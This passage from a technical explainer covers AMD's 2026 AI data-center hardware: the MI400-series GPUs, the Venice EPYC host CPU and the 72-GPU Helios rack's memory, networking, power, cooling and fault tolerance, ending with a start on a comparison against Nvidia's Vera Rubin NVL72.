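- Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which combines the MI430X with Venice processors in HPE's Cray GX5000 system, according to Peddie, in *AMD gets closer to revealing the MI430X GPU*
- Alice Recoque in France, built on the BullSequana XH3500
- Herder, at the supercomputing center HLRS in Germany
- LUMI-AI in Finland

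EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing organization, signed the LUMI-AI contract with the French manufacturer Bull on 31 August 2026. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) put the contract's value at €387.8 million, or about $427 million, including installation and maintenance. The contract does not specify the number of GPUs, so the price per chip cannot be calculated from it.

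Even the full amount, only part of which will go to AMD, is less than 3% of AMD's 2025 data center revenue. This helps explain why AMD finished the chip for AI companies first.

### What became of the MI440X?

AMD had not released the MI440X by early December 2026. No memory size, speed, price or release date had appeared, and no server maker had announced a system with it.

AMD left the MI440X out when it launched the MI400 series in July. The launch release, *AAI 2026* (AMD, 2026), names only the MI455X and the MI430X, as does a separate AMD note on the series (2026). Neither explains the omission. The MI440X still appears in a picture label on AMD's web page for the MI430X.

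AMD may have shelved the MI440X. Buyers were already waiting for Helios racks, and every MI440X would presumably have used advanced silicon and HBM4 that AMD could sell in a rack instead. Shan and colleagues noted in July that memory was scarce and suspected that this was why AMD had dropped a second tier of cheaper memory from Helios.

Companies that want AMD accelerators in their existing data centers can buy the previous generation. AMD sells the MI350X and MI355X on eight-GPU boards that fit servers designed for the MI300 series, with air or liquid cooling. At the July event it added the MI350P, a card that plugs into a standard server slot. It has 128 compute units and 144 gigabytes of memory, half as much memory as an MI355X, and uses the older HBM3E type.

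AMD tested eight of these cards in a Dell server and estimated that such a server costs about $327,000. It advertises up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as "the competition". That figure is the best result from nine load levels, all tested on one model with 70 billion parameters.

On 1 December 2026, AMD and Liqid announced a system that lets several research groups share a pool of MI350P cards. EconoTimes' *AMD, Liqid Announce Shared MI350P System for On-Premises AI Research* (2026) reported about 89,000 tokens per second from 20 GPUs. So AMD serves the market it described in January, but with an older design.

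### The MI450X and Meta's half-size chip

On 12 November 2026 AMD added the MI450X, which it had not mentioned at CES. The chip also goes into Helios racks and has the same compute speed, bandwidth and network links as the MI455X, but 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 432. AMD gave no price or availability date.

The table shows how many chips of each kind it takes just to hold the parameters of some well-known open models.

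| Model | Parameters | MI450X at 4 / 8 bits | MI455X at 4 / 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2 / 4 | 2 / 3 |

At 4 bits per parameter, 288 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 576 billion parameters, and 432 gigabytes could hold at most 864 billion. The practical limits are lower because the format's scale factors and the users' conversations also take up memory. AMD claims a little over 520 billion parameters for its earlier 288-gigabyte chips.

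Operators can spread any of these models over several chips in a rack of 72 linked GPUs, so the extra memory mainly increases the number and length of conversations the chips can hold. With Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits, an MI450X has room for about 165 conversations of 8,000 tokens, compared with 275 on an MI455X. But the MI450X reads through its smaller memory in 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 18.5 for the MI455X. If memory reads limit speed, the MI450X's total output is only about 10% lower, and each user gets tokens sooner.

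At 4 bits, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill 70% of the MI450X's memory. That leaves room for about 40 conversations, compared with 110 on the MI455X, and total output is around 45% lower. The MI450X therefore suits models well below its memory limit, while models that only just fit run better on the MI455X.

Peddie expects the MI450X to cost less, which seems likely but isn't certain, because it uses eight memory stacks instead of 12 but AMD has to buy a faster grade of memory. To reach the same bandwidth with fewer stacks, each connection must carry 11.4 gigabits per second instead of 7.6. Nvidia needs 10.7 for Rubin, and according to Shan and colleagues, memory makers had to rework their chips to reach Nvidia's target.

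Shan and colleagues also describe a version that AMD makes for Meta, one of its largest customers. It has four compute dies and six memory stacks of eight layers each, compared with eight dies and 12 stacks of 12 layers in the MI455X. If the capacity per layer is the same, it has 144 gigabytes of memory, a third as much as the MI455X.

Meta's engineers chose this design for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements that people see. Halving the GPU gives each GPU a larger share of the CPU's computing power. Nvidia made a similar version of an earlier rack for Meta. But Shan and colleagues call the half-size chip "terrible" for language models, because it falls far behind Rubin in computing power and memory. They report that most of Meta's MI455 orders are for this version, and that Meta chose it before TBD Lab, the team that develops its large models, existed. They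 expect TBD Lab to prefer Nvidia unless AMD can persuade Meta to take the full MI455X.

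## What does the Venice processor do in an AI data center?

In an AI server, a CPU known as the host runs the operating system, opens files and sends answers to users over the internet, because the GPUs cannot do these things themselves. When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the host splits the text into tokens and places the request in a queue. It then chooses which requests to process together and starts the programs that do the model's multiplications on the GPUs. After each round of new tokens, it removes finished requests from the group, adds waiting ones and sends the new text to the users. In training, the host reads text or images from storage, unpacks and shuffles them, and copies them into the GPUs' memory.

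This work involves little arithmetic but many small decisions, each depending on the one before. A GPU is bad at it because its threads run in groups that follow the same instructions.

If the host CPU is too slow, the GPUs sit idle. Suppose the host needs 2 milliseconds between rounds of tokens. An MI355X takes 36 milliseconds to read its full memory, so it would be idle about 5% of the time. An MI455X takes only 18.5 milliseconds, so the same delay would leave it idle 10% of the time, equivalent to losing seven of the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack. Software can prepare the next round while the GPUs are still working on the current one, but this helps only if the CPU finishes preparing it in time.

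In tests on older chips, AMD found that host CPUs with a high clock speed cut the delay in answering by an average of 9% with AMD's MI300 GPUs and 8% with Nvidia's H100, and by 24% in the best case. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* reports a similar effect in a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The first token arrived 13% sooner on average with a host CPU from Turin, AMD's previous EPYC generation, than with an Intel Xeon.

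### Running the tools of AI agents

A CPU's second job is to run the programs that AI agents use. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using other programs along the way. To fix a bug, for example, the model may issue commands to search the code, change a file and run the tests. A CPU runs each command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next step. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* adds that CPUs keep track of an agent's progress and coordinate its work with other applications.

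AMD expects many of the tools to run on separate servers, which it calls agent sandboxes, rather than on the host, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do outside it.

Slow tools can waste GPU capacity too. While an agent waits for its tests to finish, the GPU can serve other users, but the agent's KV cache still takes up memory unless the operator moves it elsewhere or discards it and recomputes it later. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, an agent that has read 80,000 tokens of code and test results has a cache of about 13 gigabytes. An MI455X has room for only 27 such agents, including those that are waiting.

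AI agents mostly add CPU work to a data center without replacing its GPU work. The tools an agent uses run much more efficiently on CPUs, but the large language model that directs them still usually runs on GPUs. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, attributes the new demand for CPUs to this efficiency, but applies it to agents as a whole.

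### From the January preview to the July launch

In January AMD showed Venice mainly as a part of Helios. According to TweakTown's *AMD shows off next-gen Zen 6-based EPYC 'Venice CPU, Instinct MI455X GPU*, Helios would have one Venice processor for every four MI455X chips, with up to 256 cores in each Venice and up to 4,600 in a rack. A core is a part of the processor that can run a program independently of the other cores. AMD had disclosed the number of cores, the memory bandwidth and an expected performance gain of 70% before the show.

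AMD launched Venice on 23 July 2026 as the EPYC 9006 series and raised the claimed gain to as much as 80%. TSMC makes Venice on the same 2-nanometer process as the MI455X's compute dies. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, it is the first 2-nanometer server chip for x86, the instruction set that AMD and Intel share.

| | Turin | Venice |
|---|---|---|
| Most cores | 192 | 256 |
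| Most threads | 384 | 512 |
| Most cores in a 5 GHz model | 64 | 96 |
| Memory channels | 12 | 16 |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 0.6 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| PCI Express generation | 5 | 6 |

Each core can handle two threads, so it can work on one while the other waits for data. Unlike GPU threads, these can belong to different programs.

The memory bandwidth depends on the modules that the buyer installs. Each channel carries 8 bytes per transfer, and the fastest modules, called MRDIMMs, make 12.8 billion transfers per second:

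16 channels × 8 bytes × 12.8 billion ≈ 1,640 gigabytes per second

With standard modules, which make 8 billion transfers per second, the total is about 1,020 gigabytes per second. Even the higher figure is only 7% of the bandwidth one MI455X gets from its HBM4.

PCI Express (PCIe) connects a processor to GPUs, network cards and storage. Generation 6 doubles the speed of each connection, or lane, to 64 gigabits per second. StorageReview lists 128 lanes for the largest Venice models, but xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* lists 96.

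The full series will not be out until late 2027. StorageReview lists a smaller version with up to 128 cores for the first half of that year. Venice-X, the version with extra cache, and Verano, a 72-core host processor for the next Helios rack, should follow in the second half.

### Why Helios uses the 96-core version

AMD builds Venice with two versions of its Zen 6 core. The smaller one, Zen 6c, uses less power, and xpu.pub reports that AMD fits 32 of them on a die, so eight dies hold 256 cores. The standard Zen 6 core can run at a higher clock speed, but AMD puts only 12 on a die, so eight dies hold 96.

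The 256-core EPYC 9996 has a base speed of 2.55 gigahertz and a maximum of 4.1, according to M Computers' *6th Generation AMD EPYC Processors*. The 96-core 9686F has a base speed of 3.4 gigahertz and a maximum of 5. The 9996 draws up to 600 watts, or about 2.3 watts for each of its compact cores, while the 9686F draws up to 500 watts, or about 5.2 for each of its standard cores.

A host needs fast cores more than it needs many cores. It must finish with one round of tokens before starting the next, and extra cores do little to speed up sequential steps. Raising the clock speed from 4.1 to 5 gigahertz would cut the 2-millisecond delay in the earlier example to about 1.6 milliseconds. With 96 cores for four GPUs, there are still 24 cores per GPU.

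Each compute tray in a standard Helios rack therefore has the EPYC 9G76, a version of the 96-core chip that AMD makes for Helios. The rack has 18 × 96 = 1,728 CPU cores, far fewer than the 4,600 AMD gave in January, which assumed the 256-core chip in all 18 trays (18 × 256 = 4,608). Customers can still choose the 256-core chip, since it fits the same socket, and it would make sense for those who want to run many agents' tools inside the rack.

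### How AMD compares Venice with Intel and Nvidia

AMD advertises Venice as the processor with the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack. According to its footnotes, AMD used the number of threads as a stand-in for the number of agents instead of counting agents, so it assumes a 512-thread chip runs twice as many agents as a 256-thread chip.

A chip's thread count is a poor guide to how many agents it can serve. Dozens of agents could share a thread while they wait for their language models, since waiting hardly uses the CPU, but one agent compiling a large program might keep 50 threads busy. Two threads on the same core also share its circuits, so together they do less than twice the work of one thread running alone.

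AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) offers better evidence, because AMD's engineers timed real programs for each stage of an agent's work except the large language model. To test the tools, they recorded the commands a model issued during several tasks and replayed them on each processor. They compared Venice with Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, Amazon's Graviton5 server processor and Turin. The table sets the Xeon's result in each test to 1.

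| Test | Graviton5 | Turin, 192 cores | Venice, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of a machine-learning workflow | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Searching for similar items | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Databases | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Average of all stages | – | 1.8 | 2.7 |

These figures measure the total work a fully loaded chip does, so a single agent would not necessarily finish 2.7 times sooner. AMD also tested the Xeon with slower memory than Venice, at 6.4 billion transfers per second against 8 billion, although it used 8.8-billion modules with the same Xeon in its scientific tests. The slower memory would matter most for programs that read a lot of data. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Turin had the same slower modules and still beat the Xeon by 82%.

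On SPECrate 2017, a standard test that runs many copies of ordinary programs at once, AMD estimates 4,900 points for Venice, against a published 2,510 for the Xeon. Venice's list price is $14,904 and the Xeon's is $13,955, so Venice offers nearly twice the throughput at a 7% higher price. However, the Xeon dates from 2024, and Intel plans its successor for 2027.

Another claim, that GPUs produce 1.8 times as many tokens with a Venice host as with a Turin host, applies to an unusual case. According to StorageReview, it rests on a test in which the GPU had to fetch the parameters of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, from the CPU's memory. The PCIe connection limited the speed, so AMD projected a gain from a connection twice as fast. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 60 gigabytes. One MI455X could hold seven copies in its own memory, so an operator with that GPU would have no reason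 to run the model this way.

The comparisons with Vera, the 88-core processor in Nvidia's competing rack, are less certain because Vera had not shipped in July and AMD worked from Nvidia's published specifications. AMD calculated that a rack limited to 100 kilowatts could hold 2.08 times as many cores with Venice as with Vera and deliver 3.3 times the general-purpose performance.

AMD estimates that a server with two 256-core Venice chips would score 2,070 on the newer SPECrate 2026, 2.2 times its estimate of 925 for Vera. If the Vera figure is also for two chips, Venice has 2.9 times as many cores and threads, so comparing thread counts overstates its lead by about 30%. A compact Venice core would then also do less work than a Vera core.

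The 96-core version does better per core. AMD estimated an 11% lead over Vera in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*, published before the launch. After Nvidia released its own results for Vera, AMD repeated the comparison with the same compiler and raised the lead to 20%. xpu.pub expects few customers to choose between the two chips. Vera uses the Arm instruction set, so software compiled for x86 servers would not run on it unchanged.

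### Helion and the demand for server processors

On 12 October 2026 AMD announced Helion, a rack design that server makers can build and sell for running agents. Killian (2026) reported in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores* that operators can install it next to Helios or on its own. A mixed version has up to 16 GPUs.

AMD first said a CPU rack would hold up to 32,768 cores, or 128 of the largest Venice chips. In November, Su raised the maximum to 144 processors with nearly 74,000 threads, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. A standard Helios rack has 3,456 CPU threads, and the GPUs may need most of them, so a company running many agents has good reason to buy separate CPU racks.

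Power limits may keep many Helion racks below that maximum. Udinmwen's *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack* (2026) noted that AMD's slides did not mention power or cooling. EconoTimes' *AMD's Helion Range Has More Than 10 Certified Rack Models* (2026) later gave ratings of about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 with air.

In July, AMD modeled a rack of 192 Venice chips that drew 269 kilowatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including memory and other parts. At that rate, 120 kilowatts would be enough for about 85 chips. A rack with 144 chips would need either more power or the EPYC 9956, which has the same 256 cores but draws 400 watts.

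AMD delivered the first Venice processors to paying customers in the third quarter of 2026. Su said on 3 November that manufacturers had committed to more than 240 server models with Venice, 20% more than with Turin. The first of these models and the first Helios racks were due by the end of the year. Cloud companies were installing Venice and planned to rent it out from early 2027.

Most of the growth so far has come from Turin. AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses each more than doubled in the third quarter, exceeding AMD's forecast of just over 80% growth. Su attributed much of the cloud demand to agents, which she called "the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud". OpenAI chose Turin as the host for its first custom AI chips.

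AMD expects server revenue to double again in 2027, which would require many more chips. StorageReview reported in July that demand for AMD's best server processors exceeded supply and that customers were waiting longer for them. Su has said that AMD will increase supply substantially in 2027. But TSMC uses the same 2-nanometer process for Venice and the MI455X, so AMD may have to split production capacity between its CPUs and GPUs.

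## How does a Helios rack join 72 chips into one machine?

Fast links connected at most eight GPUs in AMD's earlier servers. Helios extends them to 72, mainly because of how developers now build their largest models.

### Why eight GPUs became too few

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 256 such experts in each of 58 layers and sends each token to eight per layer. As a result, it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

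The design saves arithmetic, but with many users it saves little memory traffic. Different tokens go to different experts, so nearly all the experts have work in every round, and the GPUs have to read nearly all the parameters. A small group of GPUs then reads a lot of data for only a few tokens per expert.

Suppose each MI455X serves 100 users, and DeepSeek-R1 uses 8 bits per parameter. The operator divides the model's experts, which hold about 654 billion parameters, among the GPUs. Each GPU also keeps its own copy of the other 17 billion parameters.

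| | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Users served together | 800 | 7,200 |
| Experts per layer on each GPU | 32 | 3 or 4 |
| Parameters each GPU reads per round | 99 GB | 26 GB |
| Time to read them | 4.2 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Average tokens per expert in each round | 25 | 225 |

In the larger group, each time a GPU reads an expert's parameters, it uses them for 225 tokens instead of 25. That is much closer to the roughly 430 tokens at which the arithmetic would take as long as the reading. Each GPU also has 73 more gigabytes for its users' conversations.

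The drawback is the traffic between GPUs. In every layer, a token's data has to reach the GPUs that hold its eight experts, and the results have to come back. For DeepSeek-R1 the data is a list of 7,168 numbers. If each number takes one byte on the way out and two on the way back, the traffic is:

- per layer, 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 172 kilobytes
- per token, 58 layers × 172 kilobytes ≈ 10 megabytes

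A GPU that worked this way at 21,333 tokens per second, the speed in AMD's DeepSeek-R1 test, would send about 213 gigabytes per second. StorageReview lists an MI355X's connection to other servers at 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. DeepSeek's developers reduced this kind of traffic by restricting each token to experts on at most four servers, but even half of the 213 gigabytes would be too much for that connection. Inside a Helios rack, each GPU can send 1,800 gigabytes per second, so the full traffic would use about 12% of its capacity.

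Delay also matters, because each layer has to finish before the next can start. With two exchanges in each of 58 layers, each token requires 116 exchanges in a row. If each exchange took 20 microseconds between servers and 5 within a rack (made-up but plausible values), the total delay per token would be 2.3 milliseconds between servers and 0.6 within a rack.

According to StorageReview, for two generations Nvidia's NVLink connections were the only way to get top performance from mixture-of-experts models spread over many GPUs.

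### The cabinet and its trays

Helios uses Open Rack Wide, a cabinet format that AMD developed with Meta through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs. The cabinet is 1.3 meters deep and 1.2 meters wide. That is twice as wide as the group's previous format, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026).

Eighteen compute trays sit in two banks of nine, with six switch trays between them. Each compute tray has four MI455X chips, one 96-core Venice processor, a terabyte of ordinary memory and five solid-state drives. This is AMD's reference design, and customers can change the processor, the memory and the network cards.

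A compute tray weighs 170 pounds (77 kilograms), so all 18 weigh about 1.4 tonnes. The rack that Su showed at CES weighed 3.2 tonnes and put a load of about 2 tonnes on each square meter of floor. A cabinet half as wide with the same contents would double the load per square meter.

Four cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack connect the compute trays to the switch trays. The connectors meet as a technician pushes a tray in, so nobody has to plug in thousands of cables by hand. Seating a compute tray takes 265 pounds of force, according to ServeTheHome, and a switch tray, which has 1,728 pairs of wires to connect, takes about 690 pounds, so technicians use lever handles that run nearly the full width of the tray.

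AMD chose copper over optical fiber to save money and power, according to ServeTheHome. But copper carries such fast signals only a short distance, which is a good reason to pack the GPUs into one cabinet. Ordinary circuit boards also weaken the signals, so AMD runs the fastest signals through cables above the boards and adds retimers, small chips that restore a signal along the way.

### Power, cooling and price

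A Helios rack draws between 225 and 245 kilowatts, depending on its workload. The upper figure is about the average draw of 200 American homes, or 3.4 kilowatts per GPU when the rack's other equipment is included. Data Center Frontier reports that Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, designed a data center layout around 246-kilowatt Helios racks. The largest cluster in that layout draws 10.4 megawatts, enough for about 42 racks or 3,000 GPUs.

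A busbar, a thick metal conductor at the back of the rack, carries power to the trays at about 50 volts. At that voltage, 245 kilowatts requires a current of 4,900 amperes. The current heats the metal, so AMD cools even the busbar with liquid.

About 385 liters of coolant flow through the rack every minute. AMD says the liquid removes roughly 89% of the heat, or 218 kilowatts at full load. If the coolant holds as much heat as water, it leaves the rack about 8 degrees Celsius warmer than it entered. The other 27 kilowatts go into the air, as much as two or three racks of ordinary servers give off. A data center therefore needs both air conditioning and liquid cooling for Helios.

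The rack has spare power supplies, and capacitors store enough energy for an orderly shutdown if the building loses power. It also has sensors that detect and locate leaks.

AMD has not confirmed a price. eWeek's *AMD Takes On Nvidia With Helios AI Platform as Microsoft Signs On* (2026) reported an estimate of $5 million to $5.5 million per rack from the research firm Futurum Group. That is $69,000 to $76,000 for each of the 72 GPUs, including its share of the processors, switches and cooling. Nine months earlier, the headline of TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree* (2025) gave a price of $3 million per rack. Neither number is a list price, so the difference is poor evidence that Helios became more expensive.

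A rack running at 245 kilowatts all year would use about 2.1 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $170,000, or about 3% of the estimated purchase price.

### Three networks in one rack

Each compute tray is part of three separate networks. The table gives per-GPU speeds in one direction and rack totals in both directions, which is how AMD advertises them.

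| Network | What it connects | Hardware | Per GPU, one way | Per rack, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front end | Trays to users and storage | One 400 Gb/s card per tray | 12.5 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Scale-out | GPUs in different racks | Three 800 Gb/s cards per GPU | 300 GB/s | 43 TB/s |
| Scale-up | The 72 GPUs in the rack | 36 links of 400 Gb/s per GPU | 1,800 GB/s | 260 TB/s |

A question to a chatbot arrives over the front-end network and enters the tray through Salina, an AMD network card with its own programmable processor. Salina can also run a firewall and encrypt traffic so that the Venice processor doesn't have to.

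Salina can also move a waiting AI agent's KV cache out of GPU memory to the CPU's memory, a local drive or remote storage, and bring it back when the agent resumes. At 50 gigabytes per second, the 13-gigabyte cache of an agent that has read 80,000 tokens would take about a quarter of a second to return over the network. Recomputing it would take more than half a second, even at the MI455X's peak FP8 speed. But four GPUs share the card, so agents would wait longer if several resumed at once.

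The scale-out network's Vulcano cards connect directly to the GPUs, so data traveling between racks doesn't pass through the CPU. The cards can use MRC, a protocol that OpenAI developed with AMD and other companies. MRC spreads the packets of one message over many paths, and the sender resends only the lost packets.

Customers can choose two Vulcano cards per GPU instead of three. AMD simulated a training run on 8,000 GPUs and found that the third card made the run finish about 13% faster. In July AMD reported a measured scale-out speed of 190 gigabytes per second. If that figure is for one direction, it is 95% of the peak with two cards and 63% with three.

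### How 72 GPUs share 12 switches

In an MI355X server, each GPU has a direct link to each of the seven others. Wiring 72 GPUs the same way would require 71 links per GPU and 2,556 in total. Each GPU would also have to divide its bandwidth of 1,800 gigabytes per second among its 71 links, leaving only 25 gigabytes per second for each.

Helios connects its GPUs through switches. Each of the six switch trays contains two switch chips, and every GPU has three links to each of the 12 chips. Data between any two GPUs therefore passes through exactly one switch chip, even when, as ServeTheHome points out, both GPUs are in the same tray. This means software doesn't have to consider which GPUs are close together. A GPU can also use its full bandwidth to reach a single other GPU.

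The advertised scale-up bandwidth follows from the number of links:

- each GPU has 12 switches × 3 links = 36 links
- in one direction, they carry 36 × 400 gigabits per second = 14,400 gigabits, or 1.8 terabytes, per second
- in both directions, they carry 3.6 terabytes per second
- for 72 GPUs, the total is 72 × 3.6 = 259 terabytes per second, which AMD rounds to 260

Calculating from the switches gives the same result. Each switch has 72 × 3 = 216 links and carries 10.8 terabytes per second in each direction, so 12 switches carry 130 terabytes per second one way and 259 both ways. ServeTheHome gives 21.6 terabytes per second for a tray with two switches, and StorageReview gives the same number for a single switch, because only StorageReview counts both directions.

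AMD's total also counts every byte twice, once when it leaves a GPU and once when it arrives at another. So the rack's GPUs can send each other at most 130 terabytes of data per second combined.

The rack's 2.9 exaflops at FP4 are likewise 72 times the speed of one chip. When AMD rounded the figure up to 3 at CES, it added about as much computing power as two and a half extra GPUs. The memory figures in the launch statement from AMD (2026) are simple sums too:

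- GPU memory is 72 × 432 gigabytes = 31,104 gigabytes, or 31 terabytes
- memory bandwidth is 72 × 23.3 terabytes per second = 1,678 terabytes, or 1.7 petabytes, per second

Apart from the faster memory, the rack that AMD launched was very close to its projections from the year before, according to ServeTheHome.

Each GPU in the rack can read and write the memory of all the others, which AMD calls "a single load-store domain". This makes the rack more like one machine than 72 unconnected chips, which would have the same total speed and memory. A GPU reads its own memory at 23.3 terabytes per second and another GPU's at no more than 1.8, about 13 times slower. Programmers therefore still have to divide a model so that most of the data each GPU needs is in its own memory.

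### Memory operations over Ethernet

An ordinary network carries messages between programs on different computers, but a GPU needs different rules to access another GPU's memory directly. Helios uses the rules of Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), an open standard from an industry consortium. According to ServeTheHome, switch chips built for UALink were not ready in time for Helios, so AMD sends UALink's memory operations through Ethernet switches. AMD calls this UALink over Ethernet, or UALoE.

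A read from another GPU's memory works like this:

1. A program on GPU B makes part of its memory available, and a program on GPU A adds it to its own range of addresses.
2. When the program on A reads one of those addresses, A's hardware detects that the data is on B and puts the request into an Ethernet packet.
3. A switch looks up the packet's destination in a fixed table and forwards it to B.
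4. B's hardware reads the data from memory and sends it back through a switch.

For larger transfers, the GPU has separate copying circuits, called DMA (direct memory access) engines, so the compute units can continue their arithmetic. The engines divide a transfer among the available links and avoid congested ones, so programmers don't need to know how AMD has wired the rack.

The switch chip is Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, which cloud companies also use in their ordinary data center networks. It has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second, and Helios uses 432 of them.

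In June, Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that the downsides of Ethernet "could hamstring performance". Engineers designed Ethernet to connect all kinds of computers, not to fetch small pieces of data from memory. Switches can discard packets when too many arrive at once, and each packet carries extra data such as addresses and error checks.

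The extra data matters most for small requests. Standard Ethernet adds 38 bytes to each packet, including the gap before the next one. Useful data therefore takes up only 63% of the link's capacity when each packet carries 64 bytes from memory, compared with 96% when each carries 1,024 bytes.

Part of AMD's argument for Ethernet is that the switches already exist and customers know them. AMD also described several technical measures in August at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), UALoE combines small operations into larger packets and adjusts how many it combines. Fuller packets use the links better, but the first operation in a packet may have to wait for the others. If a packet is lost or damaged, the hardware resends it without involving the program.

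The rack's layout also avoids some congestion. In a large data center, packets pass through several levels of switches, and traffic from many sources can collide at each level. A Helios rack has only one level. When a switch runs short of buffer space, it can signal the senders to pause before it has to discard packets.

AMD measured 3.2 terabytes per second of scale-up bandwidth per GPU, or 89% of the 3.6-terabyte peak. This is good evidence that Ethernet does not badly limit large transfers. Ethernet should also suit the exchanges in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sends at least 7 kilobytes at a time, enough to fill large packets. But AMD measured bandwidth, and delay matters more for a chatbot with few users, so Shilov's concern is harder to dismiss for services that promise very fast answers.

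### What happens when a part fails

A rack with 72 GPUs and more than ten thousand pairs of high-speed wires will have frequent faults. During training, all the GPUs work on the same job, so if one fails, the operator has to go back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. With a checkpoint every half hour, a failure erases 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting takes additional time.

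AMD designed the scale-up network to keep a job running at lower speed when part of the network fails. Every GPU connects to all 12 switches, so traffic can move to the ones that still work.

| Failure | Share of a GPU's bandwidth lost | Bandwidth left, both ways | Effect on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 1/36, about 3% | 3.5 TB/s | Continues |
| One switch chip | 1/12, about 8% | 3.3 TB/s | Continues |
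| One switch tray | 1/6, about 17% | 3.0 TB/s | Continues |
| One compute tray | Four GPUs lost | – | Restarts from a checkpoint |

A failed switch affects all 72 GPUs. A failed link affects only one directly, but a slow GPU can hold up the others, so its traffic needs to be spread evenly over the links that still work. Suppose a GPU has three links to each of 12 switches, sends a twelfth of its data through each switch, and loses one link. The data sent through that switch would take 1.5 times as long, and the whole exchange would have to wait for it. If the GPU instead spread its traffic evenly over the remaining 35 links, the exchange would take only 3% longer.

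The DMA engines make this change automatically. The compute units also read and write remote memory directly, and AMD says software redistributes this traffic in about a second.

Losing a switch slows a training job less than it slows the network, because the job spends only part of its time on exchanges between GPUs. If that part is a fifth, losing one switch makes the exchanges take 9% longer and the job about 2% longer. Losing a whole switch tray slows the job by 4%. An operator would normally accept that slowdown and wait for a convenient time to make the repair.

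Technicians can replace a tray without draining the coolant while the rest of the rack runs. AMD says this causes "no disruption to the other 23 trays", but while a switch tray is being replaced, every GPU has a sixth less bandwidth.

A program called AMD Fabric Manager sets up the network, checks the wiring and coordinates the response to faults. Three copies run on processors in the switch trays. If one copy fails, the other two keep managing the network. If two fail, the last one can report the network's state but not change it.

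### Dividing a rack into Virtual Pods

Few customers need all 72 GPUs for one job all the time, so operators can divide a rack into Virtual Pods, or vPods, that work as separate systems. A pod consists of one or more compute trays, in any combination, so it can have as few as four GPUs or as many as all 72. The network hardware prevents the GPUs in one pod from accessing the memory of another.

Pods also limit the damage from a failed compute tray. The failure stops all 72 GPUs if one job uses the whole rack, but only 24 if the operator has divided the rack into three pods of six trays. However, smaller pods lose some of the advantage that a large group of GPUs has for mixture-of-experts models. As a compromise, the operator could run a job on 64 GPUs and keep the other two trays as spares or use them for less important work.

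A cloud company can rent the pods to different customers. The GPUs encrypt the data on every scale-up link, and customers can use their own keys. Operators can also split each GPU into up to eight parts, so in theory 576 customers can share one rack.

AMD acknowledged a gap in the protection in a footnote to its Hot Chips talk. On the current MI455X, a malicious hypervisor (the software that divides a computer among several customers) can undermine some of the safeguards against tampering with data. According to ServeTheHome, customers' data and models would still be confidential.

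## Is Helios faster or cheaper to run than Nvidia's Vera Rubin?

Helios is probably somewhat faster when it serves many users at once, and it may be cheaper per token, but nearly all the evidence comes from AMD. In October 2026 AMD measured 30% more tokens per GPU than Nvidia had reported for the same model, in a test with no limit on response time. No independent result for Helios had appeared by early December. Nvidia still has more mature software.

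### The two racks side by side

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has the same number of GPUs as Helios and links them at the same speed. Most of the figures in the table come from StorageReview.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| CPUs | 18 Venice (1,728 cores) | 36 Vera (3,168 cores) |
| GPU memory | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.68 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s |
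| Scale-up bandwidth, both ways | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Scale-up switch chips | 12 | 36 |
| Scale-out bandwidth per GPU, one way | 2,400 Gb/s | 1,600 Gb/s |
| CPU-to-GPU link, both ways | 256 GB/s per GPU | 1.8 TB/s per pair of GPUs |
| Peak FP4 | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops dense, 3.6 advertised |
| Peak FP8 | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
| Cabinet | Double width | Single width |

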